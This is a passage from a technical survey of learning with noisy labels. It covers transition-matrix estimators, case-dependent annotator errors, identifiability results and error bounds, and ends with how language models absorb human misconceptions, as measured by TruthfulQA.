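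Yao and colleagues prove that their estimate has a smaller error than the old one. However, the proof assumes most of this conclusion, namely that the error in the network's probabilities is at least as large as the combined errors from counting and from predicting the labels. The method still needs anchor points. In their experiments it usually estimated T better, but not on CIFAR-100 with small samples, where there were too few images per class to count reliably. When 45% of each class's labels were moved to one other class, the method raised the accuracy of forward correction from 82.5% to 91.9% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, but only from 54.7% to 55.8% on CIFAR-10.

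### The smallest triangle around the data

Li and colleagues were the first in this series to prove that one can recover T without anchor points. With three classes, the noisy posterior of a case is three numbers that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for a case that everyone labels the same way. The rows of T are the corners of a smaller triangle inside it. Since η̃(x) = Tᵀη(x), every case is an average of the three rows, weighted by its clean probabilities, so it lies within the smaller triangle. An anchor point lies on a corner of the smaller triangle.

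Without anchor points, the cloud of cases does not reach the corners of the true triangle. The old procedure, which draws a triangle through three extreme cases, can then leave some cases outside. The true triangle encloses every case, but so do many larger ones, including the outer triangle, which corresponds to perfect annotators. Li and colleagues choose the smallest triangle that encloses every case.

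The smallest triangle is the true one if the clean posteriors are "sufficiently scattered". This requires that, when we plot the clean probabilities in a triangle of their own, the shape formed by joining the outermost cases covers the circle that touches each side of that triangle at its midpoint. A second condition rules out a rotated triangle that would fit equally well. For example, suppose there are six kinds of case, one for each way of assigning probabilities of 70%, 30% and zero to the three classes. These satisfy both conditions, so the smallest triangle gives the right T even though no case is more than 70% certain.

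The condition still requires, for each class, some cases that certainly do not belong to it. The midpoint of a side represents a case divided equally between two classes with no chance of the third, and the data can cover that point only if some cases certainly do not belong to the third class. If every case has even a small chance of belonging to each class, a triangle slightly smaller than the true one also encloses the data, and the method overestimates the annotators' errors. With two classes, ruling one out is the same as being certain of the other, so the method still needs anchor points. Li and colleagues prove that their condition is weaker than requiring anchor points only when there are more than two classes.

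To find the triangle, they train the network and T together, minimising

forward-corrected cross-entropy + λ log det T

where det T, the determinant, is proportional to the triangle's area (or, with more classes, to the corresponding volume) and λ is a small constant. They also require each class's own label to be its most common one. With two classes the determinant is one minus the sum of the error rates, 0.6 in the running example and 1 for perfect annotators. Minimising it selects the noisiest explanation that fits, as in the maximal denoising of Blanchard and colleagues. With unlimited data and sufficiently scattered cases, the method recovers both T and the clean posterior. Li and colleagues give no error bound for finite data, and they consider the estimate of the noisy posterior the bottleneck.

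When they moved 45% of each class's labels to one other class, their method classified 88.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 78.9% for T-revision and 76.5% for Dual T. On CIFAR-100 it reached 58.9%, and the next best method reached 47.6%. The differences were small when the errors were spread evenly. When they removed the most confidently classified tenth of CIFAR-10 images, their method scored 84.5%. Many of the remaining images are probably still unmistakable, so this test may not show what happens when anchor points are really absent.

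### Spreading the predictions apart

Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, used the fact that errors make cases look more alike. Two claims with clean probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 differ by 0.6, but their acceptance rates, 0.42 and 0.78, differ by only 0.36. Class-dependent noise cannot increase such a difference, so among the explanations that fit the reports, the one with the most widely spread clean probabilities is a natural candidate for the truth.

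The method measures spread by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. It trains the network to minimize forward-corrected cross-entropy minus a multiple of the average distance between the predictions for random pairs of cases. Zhang and colleagues estimate T either by gradient descent along with the network, or from a running count of how often each predicted class occurs with each reported label, gradually discounting older counts.

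The estimates of T and the clean posterior provably converge to the truth if the data contain an anchor point for every class. These points must exist, but nobody has to find them, and the method doesn't rely on single probabilities. Without anchor points, it can mistake real uncertainty about the label for annotator error, as the anchor procedure does.

The table gives the error in the estimated T, measured as the average total variation distance between its rows and the true ones, times 100. Assuming no noise would give an error of 50 under the uniform noise and 40 under the paired noise, which moves 40% of each class's labels to one other class.

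| Dataset and noise | Anchor points | T-revision | Dual T | Total variation, gradient | Total variation, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 47.6 | 43.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10, paired | 39.1 | 39.1 | 19.4 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 48.6 | 31.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-100, paired | 39.8 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 37.8 | 29.5 |

The anchor procedure did little better than assuming perfect annotators, as we would expect if the network had memorised its labels. Revising T barely helped, except under uniform noise on CIFAR-100. Total variation did very well on CIFAR-10, but no method came close to the true T on CIFAR-100 with paired noise. Which version of the method did better also depended on the dataset and the noise, and someone with only noisy labels cannot check which version came closer to the truth.

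### Neighbours as repeated labels

In *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) assume that each case and its two nearest neighbours have the same true class, which removes the need to find extreme cases. The three reported labels then act like three annotators' labels for one case, and the error rates can be estimated from the pattern of agreement. Nearness is measured on the features that a neural network extracts, because similar pictures can differ greatly pixel by pixel.

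For the running example, with half of all claims true, the method would observe three numbers:

One label is "true": 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

Two neighbours are both "true": 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.45

All three are "true": 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.378

The three unknowns are the share of true claims and the two acceptance rates. Paired agreement exceeds chance by 0.45 − 0.6² = 0.09, which measures how far the two acceptance rates lie from their average of 0.6. The figure for all three labels, 0.378, shows whether the rates are equally far from that average, as they are when half the claims are true. Here 0.378 − 3 × 0.6 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.6³ = 0, so the distances are equal and half the claims are true. Each distance is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3, which gives acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.3.

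Zhu and colleagues prove that agreement among three labels is also enough with more classes, if T is invertible, each class receives its own label most often and neighbours' errors are independent. Their algorithm finds the neighbours of many randomly chosen cases, counts the combinations of labels, and searches for the T and class shares that best match the counts. Because it uses ordinary cases rather than a few extreme ones, its error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the dataset's size. The proof of this rate covers only a simple form of noise.

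The method doesn't need to search for certain cases because it assumes, in effect, that nearly every case is certain. Suppose a dataset contains many similar claims, each 40% likely to be true. Three of them will be all true or all false only 28% of the time (0.4³ + 0.6³). Neighbours in a large dataset can reliably share a true class only if their features almost determine it. This is plausible for photographs of cats and trucks but much less so for disputed claims.

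Zhu and colleagues checked the assumption on CIFAR-10 using the true labels. With features from a network trained on clean labels, a case and its two neighbours shared a class 99.99% of the time. With features from networks trained until they had memorised noisy labels, this fell to about 89% when a fifth of the labels were wrong and 80% when two fifths were. On CIFAR-100, with two fifths of the labels wrong, it was 68%. When neighbours belong to different classes, their labels disagree even if nobody made a mistake, and the method counts the disagreement as annotator error. People may also make the same mistakes on similar pictures, which would lead the method to treat those mistakes as correct labels and underestimate the error rate.

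Even so, the method did well on real human errors. Zhu and colleagues paid people to label the CIFAR-10 training images, one label per image, and their estimate of T misplaced about 5% of the probability in an average row. Forward correction with this T classified 90.6% of test images correctly, compared with 83.5% for training without correction. Co-teaching, in which two networks select probably correct examples for each other, reached 90.4%, so an accurate T gave little advantage over selecting examples.

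### A confidently selected group

In September 2026, De Juan and colleagues return to the search for extreme cases, but use a group instead of a single case. For each class j, they look for the group with the highest proportion of cases whose reported label is j, among groups that contain at least a share γ of all cases. The label frequencies in that group give row j of T. For the class "true" in the running example, one might select the 1,000 claims that a classifier ranks as most likely to be accepted, and count how many of them people accepted. If nearly all those claims are true, the proportion accepted will be close to 90%.

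The labels used for counting must be separate from those used to select the group. The error in any entry of row j is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no greater than

C(R + ε) + √(2 log(K/δ)/m)

where K is the number of classes and m the number of cases in the group.

R is the smallest share of cases from other classes that a group of the required size can contain, and ε measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best one. Both cause bias, because any false claims in the group pull its acceptance rate towards 30%. If anchor points exist, R approaches zero as the group shrinks. If the most certain claims are only 95% likely to be true, R cannot fall below 0.05, so more data will not remove the bias.

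The constant C converts impurity into error in T. It is 2 divided by a margin, which is how much more often cases of class j receive the label j than cases of any other class do. In the running example, the margin is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so C is about 3.3. If people accepted 55% of true claims and 45% of false ones, C would be 20. As annotators approach chance, their labels are less useful for identifying which cases belong in the group, and C grows without limit.

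The square root is the sampling term, the random error in counting labels, and it falls as the group grows. A smaller group is purer but gives a noisier count, so the choice of group size has to balance the two terms. If R shrinks in proportion to γ, the best group size makes the total error fall as n^(−1/3), however many features there are, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. This assumes that the method finds nearly the best group. The corresponding bound for the anchor procedure also contains the network's error at a single point, which shrinks very slowly in high dimensions.

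To see how tight the bound is, suppose the purest possible group of 1,000 claims is 1% false. For δ = 0.05, the bound's bias term is 3.3 points and its sampling term is 8.6 points. The actual bias is 0.6 points, because the expected acceptance rate is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.894, and the standard error is about 1 point. The bound shows how the error behaves, but it cannot give an error bar for a real dataset because R depends on the hidden true classes and C depends on the unknown T.

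De Juan and colleagues propose two algorithms. The threshold algorithm trains a classifier on half the data to distinguish label j from all others, ranks the other half by the classifier's scores, and picks the cutoff that gives the highest share of label j while keeping at least a minimum number of cases. It needs a good ranking but not accurate probabilities. The cost algorithm penalizes classifiers during training for accepting a case with another label and, less heavily, for rejecting any case. It tries a range of rejection penalties and keeps the group with the highest share of label j. It requires only good classification but took up to 43 times as long as the threshold algorithm.

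Choosing the cutoff on the same data used for counting weakens the guarantee. For the threshold algorithm with two classes, the sampling term in the proven error bound does not fall below 1 until the group contains more than 16,000 cases. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for smaller groups. In the experiments that tracked error against sample size, the minimum group was only 100 cases for 20,000 examples.

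The evidence for the algorithms therefore comes from the experiments, all of which used artificial noise. The table gives the average error per entry of T in percentage points. The classes are the 26 printed letters in the Letter dataset and land types in the Satellite dataset. Uniform noise made 20% of labels wrong, and paired noise changed 45% of each class's labels to one other class.

| Dataset and classifier | Uniform: anchor | Uniform: threshold | Uniform: cost | Paired: anchor | Paired: threshold | Paired: cost |
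|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, neural network | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Letter, random forest | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Satellite, random forest | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Paired noise was harder for every method, as the theory predicts, because C is higher under paired noise. On a ten-class dataset, it rises from 2.6 under uniform noise to 20 under paired noise. The new algorithms won on every dataset in this table under uniform noise, but under paired noise the anchor procedure beat the threshold algorithm on three of the four datasets and beat both new algorithms on Satellite. In a further test that gave each class a different random error rate, at least one of the new algorithms beat the anchor procedure on each dataset.

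The largest gap, on Letter, may be partly due to a poor setting for the anchor procedure. De Juan and colleagues used the case at the 97th percentile, but with 26 classes an average class makes up less than 4% of the data, so that case is close to the edge of the class or outside it. Under uniform noise, the resulting estimate was worse than assuming no errors, which would have scored 1.5. As the sample grew, the new algorithms' error kept falling, while the anchor procedure's levelled off. The experiments do not include volume minimisation, total variation or the neighbour method, so they do not show whether the new algorithms improve on those.

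### Assumptions that noisy labels cannot confirm

All these methods estimate a single T for the whole dataset, so they assume class-dependent noise, though Zhu and colleagues also apply theirs separately to small regions of the data. On Clothing1M, whose million unreliable labels contain errors made by real people or websites, uncorrected training classified 69–70% of test pictures correctly in these papers. Total variation reached 71.7%, volume minimisation 72.4% and the neighbour method 73.4%. The set-ups differ somewhat, but all these figures are below the 75.2% that Patrini and colleagues got by training on just 50,000 checked labels.

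Each method also makes an assumption about the cases, whether it concerns anchor points, scattered posteriors or neighbours. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) instead assumes that a subset of the labels is clean. It trains a model on that subset, then compares the model's predictions with the noisy labels to estimate T. If people label black cats "dog" and those pictures get into the subset, the model learns the mistake and the comparison misses it.

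One noisy label per case isn't enough to tell whether such assumptions hold. Suppose an annotator accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and no claim is more than 95% certain to be true or false. The resulting labels can be the same as those from an annotator who accepts 87% of true claims and 33% of false ones, when some claims are fully certain.

A second person's label for the same claim helps distinguish the two explanations if the two people err independently. For the claims most likely to be true, both people would accept the claim 77.4% of the time under the first explanation and 75.7% under the second. Labels from similar claims do not help, because similar claims can differ in whether they are true.

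## Errors that depend on the case, 2016 to 2026

The estimators in the previous section fit a single transition matrix to all cases, but annotators find some cases much harder than others, so a correction that is right on average can be badly wrong for a particular case.

### Human labels for pictures with known classes

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues measured how people err by collecting new labels for images whose true classes were already on record. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Three workers labelled each image independently, for a base payment of three cents per ten images. The resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10N.

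Taking one worker's label per image gives an error rate of 17–18%, and a majority vote among three workers lowers it to 9.0%. A set called "Worst" uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three gave one, and 40.2% of its labels are wrong. Building this set requires knowing the true classes, so it is a stress test rather than a sample of how people label. For CIFAR-100N, one worker chose among 100 classes for each image, and the error rate is also 40.2%.

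These rates suggest that mistakes cluster on certain images. A majority vote can fail only if at least two of the three labels are wrong. If every image had the same 17.7% chance of a wrong label and the workers erred independently, two or more labels would be wrong for 8.3% of images, and the vote would still be right for some of those. The vote was actually wrong for 9.0% of images.

Differences between classes could explain the bunching, so Wei and colleagues also compared images within each class. They used a network trained on the true labels to sort each class's images into five groups of similar pictures, then counted the reported labels in each group. If the noise depended only on class, all five groups of deer should have about the same mix of labels. The mixes differed visibly, while simulated labels with the same average T gave nearly identical mixes. A statistical test rejected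 class-dependent noise with a p-value below 10⁻³⁵. The exact p-value means little because the test reuses the same images ten times with small alterations, and it doesn't measure how much the dependence on the image matters.

The accuracy of trained networks is more informative about that. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly. DivideMix trains two networks, setting aside labels that look wrong but still using the images they were attached to.

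| Method | One worker's label | Majority vote | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0 | 87.8 | 77.7 | 55.5 |
| Forward correction | 86.9 | 88.2 | 79.8 | 57.0 |
| T-revision | 88.3 | 88.5 | 80.5 | 51.6 |
| Volume minimisation | 88.3 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 57.8 |
| Peer loss | 89.1 | 90.8 | 82.0 | 57.6 |
| DivideMix | 95.2 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 71.1 |

The methods that estimate a single T gained at most about three points over plain cross-entropy. When Wei and colleagues replaced the Worst labels with simulated class-dependent ones that had the same T, cross-entropy did 9 points better and forward correction 7 points better. With the same change on CIFAR-100N, cross-entropy did only 1.2 points better and forward correction did 0.1 points worse, so human errors are not always harder to learn from. Networks also memorised human mistakes more readily than simulated ones, probably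 because people tend to err on misleading pictures, where the wrong label fits a pattern.

Some of the mistakes in CIFAR-100N are debatable. Several pictures show a man holding a flatfish, and workers who chose "man" count as wrong because the official label is "flatfish". A more serious problem for the theory is that the most common label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong.

### A misconception after correction

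Suppose that 80% of people affirm a certain false claim. In the running example, people accept 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the standard correction gives

(0.8 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.83

Taking the reports at face value gives an 80% probability that the claim is true. The correction raises this to 83%, which is even further from the truth.

This can happen even if the 30% is right on average. Suppose a tenth of false claims are misconceptions that 80% of people accept, and 24.4% of people accept each of the other false claims. The average is 30%, but no false claim has that acceptance rate. The correction gives the misconceptions a probability of 83% and the other false claims −9%, which one would have to round up to zero.

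The general formula from Menon and colleagues uses separate error rates for each case:

η(x) = (η̃(x) − e₀(x)) / (1 − e₀(x) − e₁(x))

Here e₀(x) is the chance that people accept a claim like x if it is false, and e₁(x) is the chance that they reject it if it is true. For the misconception, e₀(x) is 0.8, so the numerator is zero and the formula gives the right answer. But to use 0.8 instead of 0.3, one must already know that this is a claim people tend to fall for. One cannot learn this from the reports on the claim, and a language model trained on text that repeats the misconception has the same problem.

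### When the ranking survives

A cut at one half stays correct if, on each case, people are equally likely to err in either direction and err less than half the time. The misconception violates the second condition, because people get it wrong 80% of the time.

Even when the condition holds, errors can change the ranking of cases. Suppose claim A is 90% likely to be true and people err on it 30% of the time, while claim B is 70% likely to be true and people err on it 5% of the time. People accept A with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and B with probability 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.68. Both probabilities are correctly above one half, but B now ranks above A.

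Menon and colleagues prove that sorting claims by how often people accept them also sorts them by how likely they are to be true, provided that people's errors meet four conditions. Both error rates may depend on a claim only through a score that orders claims by their probability of being true. The rates must be highest where that probability is near one half and must not rise towards either end. As the probability increases, the rate at which people reject true claims must not increase relative to the rate at which they accept false ones. Finally, the two rates must add up to less than one for every claim.

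These conditions might hold for radiologists who struggle with borderline shadows but rarely miss obvious tumours. They rule out misconceptions, where people are wrong even though the evidence leaves no doubt.

If the conditions hold and a weighted sum of the features determines how likely a case is to be positive, the Isotron algorithm can learn the noisy posterior without knowing the error rates. It alternates between estimating the weights and fitting a rising curve that turns the weighted sum into a probability. Menon and colleagues tested it on handwritten 6s and 7s, flipping labels more often near the boundary between the digits. With 45% of the labels flipped, the Isotron classified 81% of test images correctly, compared with 69% for a standard linear method. They had first removed the images that a straight boundary could not separate with some margin, so the data were chosen to suit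 the method.

### Three independent labels for each case

To recover the probabilities themselves, we need T(x). *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) uses a theorem from the 1970s by Joseph Kruskal to show why identifying T(x) takes several labels per case. Without further assumptions, one label per case leaves even a constant T undetermined.

Kruskal's theorem is about a hidden variable with K possible values, each of which has a positive probability. There are p observed variables, which are independent of one another once the hidden value is fixed. Each observed variable i has a table Mᵢ, whose rows give its probabilities under each hidden value. The Kruskal rank of a table, Kr(Mᵢ), is the largest number r such that any r of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If

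Kr(M₁) + … + Kr(M_p) ≥ 2K + p − 1

then the distribution of the observations determines every table and the probability of every hidden value, except for which hidden value has which name.

In Liu and colleagues' application, the hidden variable is the true class of a case and the observations are different people's reports on it. They assume that the reports are independent given the case and its true class, that all the reports follow the same T(x), and that T(x) is invertible. Every table then has Kruskal rank K. With three reports, the ranks sum to 3K, which meets the required 2K + 2 whenever there are at least two classes. With two reports, they sum to only 2K, short of the required 2K + 1.

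Falling short does not prove that two labels are too few, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition. Liu (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, completes the argument with a counterexample:

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim is true | 70% | 80% |
| True claims rejected | 20% | 24.2% |
| False claims accepted | 20% | 7% |
| One person accepts | 62% | 62% |
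| Two people both accept | 46% | 46% |
| Three people all accept | 36.1% | 34.8% |

The first two kinds of acceptance rate agree to within rounding, and only the third person's label distinguishes the explanations. Even with that label, the difference would reach two standard errors only with about 6,000 claims with three labels each.

Three labels on one case are therefore not enough to apply the theorem. It assumes that we know how often each combination of labels occurs, and one case gives us only a single combination. In practice we need three labels on each of many cases that share the same T(x) and the same clean posterior.

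The requirement that every class have positive probability matters for misconceptions. Suppose 1,000 people independently judge one false claim and 800 accept it. We would expect the same result if the claim were true and people wrongly rejected it 20% of the time. The truth of the claim never varies, so the answers contain no pattern of agreement to learn from, and asking more people will not help.

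A group of similar claims, some true and some false, does produce such a pattern. As in Dawid and Skene's model, we cannot tell from the labels which kind of claim is true unless people do better than chance. If each group has its own T(x), people must do better than chance on every group, not just over the whole dataset. This condition fails if, on some subject, people accept 80% of the myths but only 40% of the surprising truths.

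Nguyen and colleagues object that it is hard to say what an invertible T(x) means for an actual annotator. They show that without that assumption, 2K − 1 independent labels are needed for K classes, which is still three for two classes but 19 for ten classes and 1,999 for a thousand. Because so many labels would be too expensive, they estimate the distribution of labels for each case from its nearest neighbours and draw extra labels from it. The drawn labels add no evidence beyond the labels people gave the neighbours, so the method depends on similar cases having similar true classes and similar errors.

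### Features in place of annotators

The variables in Kruskal's theorem don't have to be labels. Suppose we can divide the cases into known groups, each with its own constant T. Within a group, features that are independent of one another and of the reported label given the true class can act as additional annotators. A feature is informative enough if its table has Kruskal rank two or more. With one label and d such features, the condition becomes

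K + 2d ≥ 2K + (d + 1) − 1

which simplifies to d ≥ K. Two features are therefore enough for two classes, and ten for ten classes. Liu and colleagues also prove a version for unknown groups, which requires 2GK − 1 features for G groups. With five groups and ten classes, that is 99 features.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 with simulated errors compared different ways of extracting the features that the previous section's neighbour method uses to estimate T. When 40% of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the image, features from a network trained on the noisy labels gave an average error of 8.4 percentage points per entry of T, slightly worse than the 8.0 points from assuming that annotators are perfect. Features learned from the images alone reduced the error to 2.9 points. This supports keeping the noisy labels out of feature learning, although it doesn't show that the features met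 the theorem's independence condition.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, also get information about the true class from the cases themselves. In their example of photographs of house numbers, the digit on the plate causes the appearance of the picture, so the pictures tend to form clusters that match the digits even without labels. Their method trains a network to generate the pictures from a hidden class and other factors such as lighting, and to generate the reported label from the picture and the hidden class. It uses labels that seem reliable to identify which class each cluster represents. True and false claims can have much the same wording, and then there may be no clusters that separate them.

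### Two worlds with the same reports

Without extra labels or assumptions of this kind, some error is unavoidable. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove this by constructing two worlds that produce exactly the same reports. Each world has three types of claim. Type a is certainly true, type c is certainly false, and type b is uncertain:

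| | Chance that b is true | Errors on b | Share of people who accept b |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 62.5% | people reject 20% of true claims | 50% |
| World 2 | 37.5% | people accept 20% of false claims | 50% |

The best answer about b is "true" in World 1 and "false" in World 2, and giving the wrong answer raises the error rate on b claims by 25 percentage points. Types a and c are anchor points, which would reveal the error rates if the noise were class-dependent, but here they reveal only how people err on a and c.

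Let ρ be an upper limit on the sum of the two error rates for any case. Im and Grigas prove that for every method there is some problem on which its expected error rate is at least ρ/16 above the best possible one, however much data it has. They also show that if a learner ignores the noise and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest reports, that classifier's error rate is at most 3ρ above that of one chosen the same way from clean labels, plus a term that vanishes with more data. Both limits are proportional to ρ, so in that sense ignoring the noise is optimal, but the upper limit is 48 times the lower one. With ρ = 0.4, as in the two worlds above, the lower limit is 2.5 percentage points and the upper one is over 100.

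### Relative signal strength

In their 2024 paper, Zhu and colleagues get much closer limits by measuring the noise case by case. Their relative signal strength compares how clearly the reports favour one class with how clearly the facts do:

M(x) = minⱼ [maxᵢ η̃ᵢ(x) − η̃ⱼ(x)] / [maxᵢ ηᵢ(x) − ηⱼ(x)]

The numerator is the lead of the most reported class over class j, and the denominator is the lead of the most probable true class over class j. With two classes, the formula reduces to

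M(x) = (η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½)

or zero if this is negative. The table applies it to the running example and the misconception.

| Claim | Chance it is true | Chance people accept it | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly true | 1 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Probably true | 0.6 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Probably false | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Certainly false | 0 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| Misconception | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

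The strength is zero whenever the most common report is wrong. A strength above one means the reports are more decisive than the facts justify.

Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which the relative signal strength exceeds some number κ on all but a share ε of cases. For any method, the worst of these problems leads to an expected excess error of at least

((K − 1)/K) ε + a term of order 1/(κ√n)

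where n is the number of examples. If the learner ignores the noise, the excess error is never more than

ε + a term of order √(V/n)/κ, up to logarithmic factors

where V measures the complexity of the set of classifiers, which must include the best predictor of the reports. As n grows, the limits become (K − 1)ε/K and ε. For two classes that is a factor of two, and for ten classes they are almost equal.

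The first term comes from cases where the reports may be unrelated to the truth. Suppose everyone labels a certain kind of case "1", and its true class could be any of the K. The data don't favour any class, so every rule is wrong (K − 1)/K of the time, averaged over the K possibilities. Someone who ignores the noise always answers "1" and could be wrong every time.

On the remaining cases, predicting the reports well guarantees predicting the truth well. If choosing a class adds 1 point to the rate of disagreement with the reports, it adds at most 1/κ points to the real error rate. For example, suppose 2% of claims are misconceptions and the relative signal strength exceeds 0.25 on all others. A classifier whose rate of disagreement with people is half a point above the minimum has a real error rate within 2 + 0.5/0.25 = 4 points of the best possible. More data can remove the 2 points due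 to excess disagreement but not the 2 points due to misconceptions, because on those claims it only improves the prediction of what people say.

Zhu and colleagues also show when ignoring the noise causes no lasting error. If the features determine the true class of every case, the only requirement is that the correct label be the most common report on each case. If the true class can be uncertain in any way, the errors on each case must also be spread evenly over the wrong classes. This is the uniform noise that Ghosh and colleagues studied, except that its rate may differ from case to case.

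### A linear classifier on CIFAR-N

Ignoring the noise works poorly for a large network trained from scratch, because it memorises the wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by separating the learning of features from the learning of classes. They took features from DINOv2, a large vision model trained on pictures without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the noisy labels with ordinary logistic regression. A linear classifier has too little freedom to memorise many individual labels. They compared it with the published results of other methods, including ProMix, which was the strongest competitor on every set of labels:

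| Labels | ProMix | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, one worker (first set) | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, Worst | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100N | 73.8 | 83.2 |

The linear classifier did best on all sets except Worst. Much of its lead probably comes from DINOv2's features rather than from ignoring the noise. With weaker features, accuracy was lower at every noise level but still fell only slowly as noise increased.

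To see why 40% wrong labels did so little harm, Zhu and colleagues trained one linear classifier on clean labels and another on the Worst labels, then used their outputs to estimate the relative signal strength. They estimated a strength of zero for at most about 4% of images. On nearly all the others, wrong labels were numerous but did not outnumber the right ones.

### Why correction can still help

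Loss correction can still help despite these results, because the theorem concerns each method's worst result over a very broad set of problems. A claim that 54% of people accept is 40% likely to be true in some of those problems and 60% likely in others, so no single rule gets it right in both. Someone who knows the error rates of the running example can rule out the problems where the claim is 60% likely to be true and move the cut to 0.6.

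The gain from knowing T can be large. If a fifth of all claims are 40% likely to be true, a classifier that ignores the noise accepts them and is wrong about 60% of them instead of 40%. This lowers overall accuracy by 4 percentage points, and more data will not fix it. The gain was far larger in Patrini and colleagues' test on MNIST, where most labels for some digits were wrong. Correction is also meant to recover the clean probability, whereas the theorem covers only wrong classes.

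The extra assumption can also do harm. Suppose people err 20% of the time in both directions on a certain kind of claim, and 55% of them accept it. The claim is then 58% likely to be true, but the cut at 0.6 rejects it. Ignoring the noise would have given the right answer. Whether to correct therefore depends on how much one knows about the errors on that kind of case.

### What a few checked labels add

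Im and Grigas conclude that learning from these errors requires either clean labels or strong assumptions. Sometimes only a few clean labels are needed. The standard correction gives the misconception an 83% chance of being true. If that were right, three checked claims of the same kind would all turn out to be false less than 0.5% of the time. In the example with two worlds, where the chances are 62.5% and 37.5%, about 60 checked claims of type b would usually be enough to tell the worlds apart, which no number of additional reports with one label per claim could do.

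But each check gives information only about claims with the same pattern of error. If misconceptions make up 2% of claims, a random sample of 100 contains about two, and these may be about different subjects. The sample can give a good estimate of the average T but almost no information about T(x) for a particular misconception.

The same limit applies to the small trusted set that Hossain and colleagues recommended in 2026 for language-model judges. The set can reveal a kind of shared error only if it contains examples of that error.

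Deciding which claims to check is also hard. The relative signal strength would identify the claims most worth checking, but calculating it requires the clean posterior. Disagreement between annotators is easy to measure, but it is highest for claims with acceptance rates near 50%, so a limited budget might run out before anyone checked a misconception that 80% of people affirm.

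## What language models learn from contradictory text, 2021 to 2026

Web text gives many contradictory answers to the same question, and nobody has marked which are true. The argument about proper losses implies that a language model trained on this text should learn how often people give each answer. Experiments since 2021 mostly support this, but they also show that a model can become more accurate than the people it learned from if those people's errors meet certain conditions.

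### Predicting what people write

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the token that comes next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is smallest when the probability of each answer matches how often people write it in that context.

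Text differs from labelled pictures in two ways. First, the context often shows who is writing, so a model can learn one distribution for collections of folklore and another for physics textbooks, much as Dawid and Skene's method uses a separate error table for each annotator. Second, writers don't choose from a fixed list of classes, so their wrong answers can be spread over many possibilities or all be the same.

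*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether imitating people leads language models to give false answers. Its 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, were designed to produce imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have a high probability in the model's training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The smallest version gave a true but useless answer about mirrors reflecting light.

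The best model avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful, as we would expect if larger models are better at predicting their training text, including its mistakes. Larger models also gave more informative answers, and since "No comment" counts as truthful, a model can score higher by making fewer claims. This scoring effect can't fully explain the trend, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version.

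Lin and colleagues checked whether the form of the questions had confused the models. They changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. Both results suggest that the models had learned the misconceptions.

For many of these questions, the training text probably breaks the condition that the correct report be the most common one. Lin and colleagues selected for such questions. They discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more that they expected some people and models to get wrong. The 58% therefore doesn't show how often the popular answer to an ordinary question is false.

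### Truthfulness after further training

The trend with size has since reversed. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now often score highest. Small recent models also do well. In *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), four of them received ten web documents per question and chose the true answer over a false one 81–85% of the time.

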